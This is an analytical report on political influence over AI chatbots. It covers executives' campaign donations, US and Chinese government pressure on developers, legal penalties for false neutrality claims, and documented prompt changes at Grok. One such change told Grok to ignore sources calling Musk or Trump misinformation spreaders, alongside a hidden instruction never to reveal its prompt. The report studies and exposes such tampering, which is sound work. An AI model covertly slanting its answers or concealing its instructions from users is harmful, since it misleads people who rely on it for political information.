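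Changing a system prompt needs no vote, so even under the strictest structure in the table, a board could punish an executive for ordering a change only after learning about it, probably from an employee's complaint. The structures still affect L, the loss if caught, because an executive who tilted the model at Alphabet, OpenAI or Anthropic would risk their job, while Musk and Zuckerberg would not.

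### Donations and offices

Musk spends far more on elections than anyone else who runs an AI developer. He gave $486 million to candidates and committees in the 2026 midterms, nearly $200 million more than he gave in the 2024 campaign, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026). A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not give any to candidates. Federal law caps gifts to a candidate at a few thousand dollars, so nearly all of Musk's money must have gone to committees.

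Elon Musk gave more than $276 million between July and mid-October to try to save the Republican majorities in Congress, according to ABC News' *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026). One of these gifts, to the Senate Leadership Fund, a super PAC that supports Republican Senate candidates, could be the largest political donation in American history, according to Lim's *Elon Musk goes big on 2026 elections, but not from center stage* (2026). He gave another $41 million in the last days before the vote. Super PACs don't report money from the final weeks of a campaign until about a month after the election, so voters who wanted to judge Grok by its owner's donations did not have the full figure when they voted.

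Greg Brockman and his wife Anna made two gifts of $25 million in 2025, which news reports sometimes conflate. One went to MAGA Inc., Trump's main super PAC, and appears in that committee's federal filings. The other went to Leading the Future, a super PAC that backs candidates of any party who favour light regulation of AI. Leading the Future had announced another $25 million from the couple for early 2026, but the money never came. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told OpenAI's staff in June that he had no plans to give more. The public learned of this in late September, when the New York Times obtained the message.

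The table sets these gifts beside those of other developers and executives.

| Giver | Recipient | Amount | Kind of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Republican committees and candidates, 2026 midterms | $486 million | Partisan |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | MAGA Inc., 2025 | $25 million | Partisan |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future, 2025 | $25 million | AI regulation, against strict rules |
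| Anthropic | Public First Action, February 2026 | $20 million | AI regulation, for stricter rules |
| Meta | Its own committees for state elections | $65 million planned in early 2026 | AI regulation, against strict state laws |
| Sam Altman | Trump's inaugural fund, for January 2025 | $1 million | Goodwill with a president already elected |

Anthropic gave money to Public First Action, which supports candidates of both parties who want safeguards on AI. The group is a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors, but Anthropic announced the gift. Meta divided its money among several committees, including one for Republicans in Texas and another for Democrats in Illinois. Altman paid for his inaugural gift personally, while Meta and Google each gave $1 million as companies. An inaugural fund pays for ceremonies after the election, so these gifts are better evidence of wanting access to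 a president than of wanting him to win. DeepSeek doesn't appear in the table because US law bars foreign nationals from spending on American elections.

Investors can be partisan too. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic, has given tens of millions of dollars to Democratic committees. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with stakes in many AI companies, has put $50 million into Leading the Future, as Stan notes. Neither Moskovitz nor the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen can choose a majority of a developer's directors, so they have less power over a model than Musk or Zuckerberg, but Andreessen sits on Meta's board and can question its managers directly.

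Several people in these companies have also held public office or advised the government. Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency, a White House cost-cutting office, from January to May 2025. He then quarrelled publicly with Trump and announced his own party, before returning as the Republicans' largest donor. Anyone testing whether Grok favoured Musk's interests therefore has to establish what they were in the month of the test, because a favourable answer about Trump would have suited Musk in March 2025 but not in July.

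In March 2026 Trump named Zuckerberg, Brin and Andreessen to his council of advisers on science and technology. A photograph in MPR News' *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026) shows Musk and Zuckerberg with Trump outside the White House on 29 September, after a meeting on AI. Anthropic has ties to both parties. It employs Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology policy in Joe Biden's White House, and in February 2026 it appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first term, to its board. These posts give their holders something to lose if the president dislikes what their company's chatbot says about him, although none of them lets anyone in government edit a model.

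### Which answers each kind of spending gives a reason to tilt

A partisan donor has reason to care how a model answers questions that compare parties and candidates, such as whether the president's policies brought inflation down or whether a charge against a senator is serious. A model could also help one side by mentioning that side's scandals only when the user asks about them. Any bias from Musk's or Brockman's politics would be expected to favor Republicans, so a test would look for answers that lean right where models usually lean left.

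AI companies and executives who spend money to influence AI regulation have a reason to slant their models' answers about the politicians involved, and a test of left-right bias can miss that slant entirely. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of New York's state assembly, sponsored the state's law on the safety of advanced AI models and then ran for Congress. In the Democratic primary, Leading the Future, funded by OpenAI's president, campaigned against him, and Public First Action, funded by Anthropic, campaigned for him. New Yorkers who asked ChatGPT or Claude about Bores were therefore using a product whose maker, or its president, had paid to influence the race. Every candidate in that primary was a Democrat, so a slant for or against Bores would not have changed either model's score for partisan lean.

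Money from the two companies backed opposite sides, so each model's answers can be used to check the other's. If ChatGPT and Claude both gave favourable answers about the New York law, the developer's self-interest could explain Claude's answer but not ChatGPT's. If ChatGPT's answer focused on the cost to start-ups and Claude's on the danger of accidents, each would lean towards the interests of the people who run the company behind it, though perhaps only because each company's staff believe what they write into the guidelines.

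Some gifts don't fit neatly into either kind. Brockman told Wired in February 2026 that his political giving served OpenAI's mission, which suggests that he may have supported MAGA Inc. because of AI policy. A donor with that motive has less reason to want Republican voters persuaded and more reason to avoid answers that annoy the president. Answers about Trump himself, such as whether he lost the 2020 election, would then be more important to watch than answers about the party's programme on taxes or abortion.

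Donations also give a rough estimate of G, the gain from tilting a model. Musk was willing to pay $486 million to improve Republicans' chances. If a tilted Grok could help them as much as all of that money did, which is probably an overestimate, the gain would be worth about $486 million to him. If exposure cut SpaceX's value by 1%, costing him $8.2 billion, a 6% chance of being caught would be enough to deter him. If it cut the value by less than 0.06%, he would gain even if he were certain to be caught. The reaction of SpaceX's investors therefore matters more than the size of the donation, and they have been shareholders in a public company that owns a chatbot for only a few months.

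This estimate is based on the assumption that Musk weighs money against politics at a fixed rate. He may value the outcome at much more than he paid, or his donations may have bought access to Trump that he could not have gained by tilting a chatbot. Still, the calculation shows why a large donor with a large stake in the company is not necessarily the worst risk. Someone who gave $1 million and owned no shares would have less to gain from a tilt, but might have only a job to lose.

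### Whether giving in a personal capacity separates the donor from the model

OpenAI responded to the questions about Brockman on 1 June 2026 in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*. The company wrote that it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and had no committee funded by its employees, and it promised to be transparent if this changed. It also wrote that the Brockmans had supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI does not direct the group or have any insight into its operations.

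Much of this is easy to check, because super PACs must name their donors in federal filings. But the wording doesn't rule out gifts to committees for state ballot measures or to nonprofits that campaign without naming their donors. It also mentions Leading the Future but not MAGA Inc., although the gift to MAGA Inc. is more relevant to whether ChatGPT treats the parties alike.

The defence is a good answer to the question of who speaks for OpenAI, because the company's employees have given to opposing causes. Stan reports that in July 2026 a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes Leading the Future. If every private gift counted as the company's view, OpenAI would both support and oppose the same candidates.

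But whether the money was personal or the company's doesn't matter to someone who relies on ChatGPT for political information and worries that a person with influence over the model wants one side to win. A personal gift is arguably stronger evidence of that, since a company may give to both parties to stay on good terms with whoever wins, while a couple who spend $25 million of their own on one president's committee presumably want him to succeed. Musk's $486 million was also personal, and few people would accept that as proof that his politics cannot affect Grok.

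Brockman is OpenAI's president and one of its founders, so engineers would probably take a request from him seriously. He doesn't control the board, though, and his colleagues have shown that they will object. OpenAI employees criticised the gift to Leading the Future as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Stan. In his message to staff, Brockman wrote that he felt "terrible" about how the super PAC kept reflecting on the company. The Guardrails Alliance claimed that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had changed his mind, but it had an obvious interest in saying so, and Brockman himself mentioned only the distraction.

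The episode partly supports OpenAI's defence. If staff can make the company's president regret a legal, private donation, they could make far more trouble over a secret order to slant ChatGPT, which makes such an order more likely to be exposed and more damaging if it is. But the episode also weakens the defence, because Brockman conceded in his message that people inside and outside the company did not see the gift as separate from OpenAI.

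OpenAI could make the separation more convincing by publishing who may approve changes to ChatGPT's political behaviour, excluding from those decisions any executive who has given more than, say, $1 million to a campaign, and letting an outsider inspect the record. The June statement contained no such rules. Anthropic would need them too. Its $20 million came from the company, so it can't attribute the donation to an individual, and a recusal rule for donors would cover the whole management. It would have to let people whom management could not overrule decide how its model handles questions about AI regulation.

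### What happened when politically active people owned the news

The best-known evidence that media owners mostly don't shape what their outlets publish comes from *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), by the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro. They looked for phrases that one party's members of Congress used much more often than the other's. Republicans said "death tax", for example, where Democrats said "estate tax". They then counted these phrases in more than 400 American daily newspapers to score how Republican each paper's language was.

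Newspapers in conservative areas sounded more Republican, and readers' preferences accounted for about a fifth of the variation in slant. The owner's identity explained far less. Among newspapers sold in similar areas, two with the same owner were hardly more alike than two with different owners. The usual explanation is that a chain that pushed one line everywhere would lose readers in half of its towns.

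Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain found a different result for television in *Local News and National Politics* (2019). They used transcripts from 743 local stations to study how coverage changed after Sinclair Broadcast Group, a chain with conservative owners, bought a group of stations in 2017. Compared with other stations in the same markets, the stations Sinclair bought gave more time to national politics and less to local politics, and their coverage moved significantly to the right. The stations lost only a few viewers.

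Martin and McCrain's design is better at showing cause because they followed the same stations before and after the sale. Gentzkow and Shapiro mostly compared papers at one point in time, when chains might already have bought papers that suited them. But the two findings are compatible. The newspaper study describes the average chain owner, who presumably wanted profits above all, while the Sinclair study describes a single owner with known political commitments. Together they suggest that most owners let the market set slant, but that a determined owner can change it.

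An AI developer with a politically active controlling owner resembles Sinclair more than it resembles a newspaper chain. Sinclair could require all of its stations to broadcast the same commentary, much as a developer can apply one system prompt to every conversation. A newspaper chain in the 2000s had to work through dozens of editors, each of whom knew the local readers and might refuse. Sinclair also lost few viewers, as one would expect if audiences rarely notice a slant or don't mind it. In the experiments with slanted writing assistants, most users didn't notice the slant.

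In other ways chatbots are more like the newspapers. ChatGPT and Gemini have users of every political persuasion, and a company that offends half of them loses subscriptions because switching to a competitor is easy. That pressure is strongest on a developer that depends on sales to the general public, and weaker on one whose owner can cover its losses from another business, as SpaceX can. Sheldon Adelson, an American casino owner, kept the free Israeli newspaper *Israel Hayom* going at a loss for years, and Guy Grossman, Yotam Margalit and Tamar Mitts found in 2022 that it had won votes for Benjamin Netanyahu's side. The newspaper study is therefore the better guide to Alphabet, and the Sinclair study is the better guide to SpaceX. Meta is harder to place because Zuckerberg has the kind of control found at Sinclair, but the company sells advertising aimed at an audience as mixed as Google's.

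Newspapers have also tried to bind their owners in advance. The Scott Trust has owned the *Guardian* since 1936 and appoints its editor, so no private owner can dictate what the paper prints. Rupert Murdoch accepted a weaker arrangement when he bought *The Times* of London in 1981. He formally promised not to interfere with the editor, and independent directors had to approve any editor's appointment or dismissal. Harold Evans, the first editor under this arrangement, resigned after about a year and accused Murdoch of breaking his promises. The directors could block a dismissal, but they couldn't protect an editor from pressure to resign.

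A similar trust for an AI developer would have to appoint whoever writes the model's behaviour specification and be the only body that can dismiss them. It would also need to see every change to the system prompt, because an owner could otherwise use the prompt to change the model's behaviour without changing the specification. Anthropic's trust comes closest among the six developers, but its purpose is the long-term benefit of humanity, and it elects directors without approving what Claude says about politics. Musk could set up such a trust for Grok and give it powers that his votes cannot revoke, so that a promise of neutrality from him would no longer depend on his continuing to want it.

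## What governments demand of model answers, and what a broken promise costs

Even a developer whose owners have never given to a campaign is exposed to political pressure, because governments buy its models, regulate it and can investigate it. An official who dislikes a chatbot's answers can therefore hurt its developer without a new law. Anthropic signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon in July 2025. Lawfare, citing Congress's auditors, reports that federal agencies use language models in a growing range of their work.

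Such threats add to G, the gain from tilting a model. Suppose a developer thinks that answers critical of the president carry a 1% risk of losing $3 billion in business. Softening those answers is then worth $30 million, more than the Brockmans gave to MAGA Inc. The 1% and the $3 billion are invented, though Anthropic told a court in 2026 that its dispute with the government could cost it several billion dollars.

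### The order on "woke AI"

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that Trump signed on 23 July 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

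On 11 December, the director of the White House budget office issued guidance on how to apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeats both definitions but omits the words "such as DEI". The guidance therefore reads more even-handedly than the order, but it doesn't amend the order, which still labels only one side's ideas a dogma.

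The word "intentionally" greatly narrows the ban on built-in judgments. A model that leans left only because of its training text doesn't violate the ban, and a model's answers alone would rarely prove intent. The exception for visible judgments narrows the ban further. A developer that tilted its model on tax policy could publish the instruction that caused the tilt and argue that any user could read it. The model might still fail the requirement to be nonpartisan, and neither document settles which rule would prevail.

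Agencies must ask every vendor for some documents and may ask for others if they want more assurance.

| Information from the vendor | When an agency asks | What it could reveal about a deliberate tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Always | Almost nothing, since it covers what users may do |
| Model, system or data card, which summarises how the developer built and tested the model | Always | A lean, if the developer tested for one and included the result |
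| User guides | Always | Almost nothing |
| A way for users to report biased answers | Always | Only a slant that users notice |
| System prompts | If it wants more assurance | An open instruction in the version the agency buys |
| The vendor's own bias tests and their methods | If it wants more assurance | A lean, but not its cause |
| Changes made to comply with foreign rules | If it wants more assurance | Another government's influence |

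An agency that asked only for the required items could easily buy a biased model from a vendor that supplied them all. Vought also advised agencies to avoid, where practical, asking for sensitive technical data such as model weights.

If a vendor breaks the terms and refuses to correct the problem, the agency can end the contract for default and charge the vendor for removing the model. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and in May the Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions for its own contracts. The guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. No agency is known to have ended a contract under these terms because of a model's political answers.

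The rules cover only products that agencies buy, and national security systems are exempt. A voter who uses ChatGPT or Grok at home can't assume that a vendor's disclosures to an agency also describe the consumer app, which may run on a different system prompt.

### The cases for and against the order

In the order, Trump argues that Americans will increasingly learn from AI, and that developers who build a social agenda into a model make it less accurate. He gave three examples without naming the companies. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in images. Another refused to make pictures celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. A third answered that nobody should "misgender" a person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Trump accepted that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, but argued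 that it has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. He also instructed the budget office to let vendors comply in different ways. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes him going beyond government purchases in his spoken remarks that day, when he encouraged all American companies to reject "poisonous Marxism" in their technology.

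Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected the same day in letters to the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Markey (2025) called the effort factually baseless and unconstitutional. He argued that Republicans mistake answers based on facts for bias. In his view, they make the same mistake about social media, where they blame platforms' politics for penalties that conservative users receive because they are more likely to share misinformation. He also saw a double standard, because congressional Republicans did not investigate after Grok posted that xAI had tried to train it to appeal to the right. Markey wrote that even if the bias were real, the government should not use its purchasing power to push companies towards particular political views. He considered the definition of neutrality vague, and warned that contracts worth millions or billions of dollars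 would give companies a strong reason to avoid answers that upset the administration.

Markey's factual evidence is weaker than his argument about incentives. Studies of what people post on social media don't show how chatbots answer, and Brookings noted that most mainstream chatbots score left of centre on political quizzes. Grok's account of its own training is also poor evidence, because a model can produce a plausible but false story about its training. Trump's examples, too, are narrower than his conclusion. Google did pause Gemini's generation of images of people in February 2024 after it produced historical figures like those he described. But that failure concerned race and sex, and none of his three examples shows a model favouring a party or a candidate.

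The vagueness matters because officials decide what counts as bias, and their view can change with an election. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* contrasts Trump's order with an earlier one by Joe Biden, which warned that AI could reproduce existing inequities and emphasised protection against unlawful discrimination. Trump has described that focus as "toxic" ideology. A developer that adjusted its models to satisfy Biden's officials in 2023 might have introduced what Trump's officials considered bias in 2025.

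### Pressure without a rule

Politicians have also gone to developers directly. In February 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed eight technology companies, including Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Musk's X, about their dealings with foreign governments over online content. In March he wrote to 16 companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, asking for records of any attempt by the Biden administration to make them restrict lawful speech through AI. The March letters were only requests, but the February subpoenas had shown that the committee was willing to compel answers.

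Jordan's subject was legitimate, because a private call from an official about a chatbot's answers would be worrying whatever the official's party. His choice of recipients is harder to defend, because he sent no letter about AI to xAI while its owner was working in Trump's White House.

That July Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's Republican attorney general, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI because three of six chatbots, when asked to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism, had put Trump last. He suggested that such answers might break Missouri's law against deceptive business practices, and demanded internal records on how the companies train their models. Reporters soon pointed out that Microsoft's Copilot had refused to rank the presidents at all, so Microsoft was accused over an answer its model hadn't given. Mistakes like this raise p, the chance that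 a neutral developer suffers anyway. Bailey left office in September, apparently without suing any of the four companies.

In a speech at Samford University in Alabama on 1 December 2026, Vice President JD Vance said that the creators of almost every powerful AI model are "extremely secular in their religious views and extremely progressive in their politics". Zimmermann (2026) covered the speech for the Washington Examiner in *Vance warns of political bias in AI models*. WOAI's *Biased Bots* (2026) quotes the passage and adds that Vance made a possible exception for Musk. Molloy (2026), in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, objected that Musk is the one person who has been caught putting his politics into a chatbot.

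Vance's reasoning, like the worry about donors, infers a slant from the politics of the people in charge, and it has the same limits. It applies equally to Musk, the largest donor to Vance's party, so the exception for him is hard to justify. Vance proposed no penalty in the passages that WOAI quotes, but a developer that sells to the government might still treat the speech as a warning.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

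The costliest clash so far between the US government and an AI developer began over permitted uses of a model, not its political answers. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, and that existing law did not address the surveillance AI makes possible.

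On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened either to declare it a "supply chain risk", a label that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems, or to invoke the Defense Production Act and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Dario Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from doing business with Anthropic. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

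The Pentagon argued that it could not trust Anthropic. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also objected that the Pentagon would have to call Anthropic for permission for any exception to the restrictions, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of its technology in an operation. Government lawyers later argued that the company might secretly change a model in advance to reflect its "moral and policy judgments".

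Judge Rita Lin rejected this on 27 August. She said nobody disputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, or that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. She also noted that Michael wrote to Amodei on 4 March, after the formal designation, that the two sides were "very close here". Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She struck down the designation and blocked both Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

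Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a different law, but a Washington appeals court upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority took seriously the risk that an overly restricted model might shut down and cause an operation to fail, and it rejected the claim of retaliation. Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. At that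 point the exclusion from military contracts stood, while Lin's ruling kept the wider bans from taking effect.

The government's lawyers warned about secret changes, a problem voters face with every developer. The Pentagon can deal with it more easily because it can test a fixed version of Claude that Anthropic cannot then change. People who use a consumer app get whichever version the developer is running that day.

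The dispute also affects developers that had no part in it. Trump used a partisan label for a company that had refused a contract term, and the resulting measures threatened billions of dollars in revenue. Another developer could reasonably conclude that it will lose money if it looks left-wing, and that the easiest way to avoid this is to change how its model talks about the administration. Nothing in Lin's order suggests that a developer has done so. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) supported Anthropic, and its co-signatories included the libertarian Cato Institute and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Concern about punishing a company for its speech therefore isn't limited to the president's opponents.

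### China's binding rules

American developers can keep their models as they are and give up federal contracts, but companies that offer chatbots to the public in mainland China have no such choice. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites subversion of state power, undermines national unity or damages the country's image. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

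A technical standard that a Chinese government committee published in early 2024 requires at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 model answers to be acceptable. The developer must also write at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and may refuse at most 5% of the second, which has to cover subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes. The model therefore has to discuss those subjects in an acceptable way rather than avoid them.

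These rules meet the conditions for a credible commitment better than most American promises of neutrality do. They set thresholds, officials can check whether a model meets them, and a company that fails can lose its right to operate. But the commitment is to the state's view, so DeepSeek could not lawfully keep a promise that its Chinese app is neutral about the Communist Party. The rules don't bind a foreign company that runs DeepSeek's freely available model on its own servers, although the model may still reflect them because of how DeepSeek trained it.

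### What a false claim could cost

No regulator or court appears to have penalised an AI developer for falsely claiming political neutrality. The closest American precedent is probably from December 2024, when the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer-protection law, accused IntelliVision of claiming without adequate evidence that its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias. IntelliVision settled without paying a fine and agreed not to make such claims unless it had reliable tests to support them.

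To win a deception case, the FTC must show that a claim is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Companies must also have evidence for a factual claim before they make it. Meta's figure of under 2% refusals is specific enough for such a case. "Maximally truth-seeking" would probably count as puffery, the legal term for boasting too vague for anyone to rely on. The law therefore gives developers a reason to prefer promises that can't be tested.

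A first offence often costs a company little, because the FTC usually can't impose a fine for it. The risk grows once the company is under an FTC order. Facebook paid nothing in 2012 when it settled charges that it had deceived users about privacy, but in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement.

State attorneys general can often seek penalties for a first violation. Missouri's law allows up to $1,000 per violation, so if a court counted each of a million users as a separate violation, the maximum would be $1 billion. Courts rarely impose penalties near such totals. Bailey would also have had to prove that a ranking of presidents on antisemitism was false or misleading, which is far harder than disproving a published refusal rate.

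Investors can sue over false statements too, if the statements were material, meaning that a reasonable investor would have considered them important. In an ordinary fraud case they must also show that the company lied or was reckless. A company that sells shares through a prospectus is liable for a material falsehood in it even if the mistake was honest. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public, as WNYC notes, and their models are most of what investors would be buying. A false statement about Grok's neutrality is less likely to be material at SpaceX, where Grok matters much less to the share price. Regulators' fines for exaggerated claims about AI have been small so far. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers a combined $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI.

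Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), a law firm's advice to clients, warns that federal vendors could face legal liability as well as lose their contracts. The budget office wants contracts to describe the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment", which could help the government's case under the False Claims Act. That law punishes companies that knowingly deceive the government to get paid. They can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties, and a whistleblower who brings the case receives between 15% and 30% of the money recovered.

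If an agency paid $20 million for a secretly tilted model and a court treated the whole price as a loss, the developer would owe $60 million, and an engineer who exposed the tilt could receive $9–18 million. The damages raise L, and the reward raises q, the chance of getting caught. Neither would probably apply if the developer tilted only its consumer app, because the false statement has to concern something the government paid for.

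Users can also punish a developer by leaving. A boycott called QuitGPT began in early 2026, partly over Brockman's gift to MAGA Inc., and grew after OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. By early March its organisers claimed more than 1.5 million participants, but they counted people who signed a pledge or shared the campaign, not only those who cancelled a subscription. Even 1.5 million users would be under 0.2% of the 800 million that ChatGPT had each week in October 2025. If all of them had cancelled a $20-a-month subscription, OpenAI would have lost about $360 million a year, but the true loss was almost certainly much smaller. The campaign targeted OpenAI's politics and contracts rather than ChatGPT's answers, so it is poor evidence of how users would react if those answers were proven to be slanted.

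In April 2025 Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta for defamation because its chatbot had falsely linked him to the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Meta settled in August and agreed to take him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI. Starbuck had a real grievance, but giving a political campaigner influence over how a model handles politics is a questionable way to make it more neutral.

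### Why the government may be unable to order neutrality

The First Amendment prevents the US government from dictating most private speech, so the government probably can't order private speakers to be balanced. In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws that restricted how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts, because their legislators believed the platforms discriminated against conservatives. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, which had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority explained that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts according to its own standards. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that it is "no job for government" to decide the right balance of private expression.

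A developer could argue that its behaviour specification is the same kind of editorial standard and that the model's answers follow from it. This argument may fail. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered in *Moody* whether a platform still expresses itself when it leaves the decisions to an AI system. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. If courts decided that answers are not the developer's speech, users could still claim a right to receive them without government interference.

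The government has more freedom as a buyer, since no company has a right to sell it a chatbot. It may specify what its own chatbot should do, but it generally can't use a contract to control what the company says elsewhere. The government's chatbot is fairly easy to keep separate from the company's other speech when the developer builds a version for agencies, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. If agencies and the public use the same model, a change made to win a contract affects all its users. The Supreme Court also held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not threaten businesses to suppress speech they dislike, and Lin relied on that case in Anthropic's favour.

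Laws against deception avoid part of this difficulty, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising. The difficulty returns if a court can't judge whether the advertisement was true without deciding whether the model is "neutral". It would be smaller if the developer had promised an average gap of less than 3 points between matched requests, as in the earlier example. The court could then apply the company's own measure without choosing a political centre.

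Without such a measure, punishing bias can also create it. Suppose a developer wants a neutral model, but tests of its slant can be wrong by up to 5 points in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. Officials fine the developer in proportion to the measured lean, and they charge four times as much for a point to the left as for a point to the right. The developer minimises its expected fine by moving the model 3 points to the right of neutral, where the test has only a 20% chance of showing a leftward lean. If a Democratic administration instead charged four times as much for leaning right, the same developer would move the model 3 points to the left.

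In this example, the developer has an incentive to slant its model's answers even if officials never ask for it and the owner has no political motive. Equal fines for slant in either direction would remove that incentive, but only if the same officials didn't also choose whom to investigate. Jordan made that kind of choice when he wrote to 16 companies and left out xAI, before anyone had measured any answers.

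## Documented changes in how models answer political questions

A motive to tilt a model doesn't show that anyone has done it. An investigator needs six facts to establish what a developer changed: the date, what the developer altered (the system prompt, the training or the search sources, for example), who asked for the change, how the answers differed before and after, how the company explained the change, and whether the company reversed it. The before-and-after comparison has to use the same questions, each asked several times, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. The investigator also needs to test the answers after a reversal, because the behaviour can persist after a company withdraws an instruction.

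Most of the known cases concern Grok, partly because xAI has intervened often and partly because changes to Grok are easier to detect. Grok answers in public on X, Musk's social network, where many people compare its replies, and users have often been able to read its system prompt. If a developer made the same changes in a private chat app, outsiders might not detect them.

### Grok in February and May 2025

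In early 2025, Grok showed little sign of its owner's politics. Musk was publicly backing the far-right AfD in Germany's February election, but Marina Adami of the Reuters Institute found Grok-2's answers about the election balanced overall. Most of its sources were official websites or mainstream, nonpartisan news organisations, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

Grok 3 came out in mid-February, and users soon got it to name Musk and Trump as people who deserved the death penalty. xAI responded by instructing it not to comment on such questions, regardless of whom they concerned. On 23 February users found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", which protected only those two men. Before that, Grok had often named Musk when people asked who spread the most misinformation on X.

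Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the instruction and said the company had removed it as soon as people pointed it out. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes him as saying that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and that Musk "was not involved at any point". Babuschkin added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not fully absorbed xAI's culture, but working at OpenAI hardly explains a wish to shield Musk from criticism. The public has only the company's account of who asked for the change.

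Babuschkin also argued that the episode showed the system worked, since users could read the prompt and catch the problem. He had a point, but the prompt also contained an instruction never to display it. He described that instruction as a precaution against Grok pasting the prompt into answers by accident.

xAI's reversal was less complete than it sounded. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that, in an April retest, Grok no longer named Musk or Trump and said the largest source of misinformation was hard to identify. xAI said it had not changed the prompt again. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that the company may have used other methods, such as further training, and notes that Babuschkin replied "Good point" to a call for more openness about such methods.

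Grok 2 and Grok 3 both gave the softened answer, so the cause is somewhat more likely to be something they shared, such as a filter or their search results, than the retraining of one model. By April there were many articles online about the February incident, and a model that searches the web might have given more cautious answers as a result, without anyone at xAI changing it.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. For several hours, the account brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right claim about the killing of white farmers, in answer to unrelated questions. A user who asked about a baseball pitcher's salary got a paragraph on farm attacks. The reply described the claim as highly debated and mentioned that a South African court had dismissed it as imagined, so the change affected which subject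 Grok raised more than the conclusion it gave.

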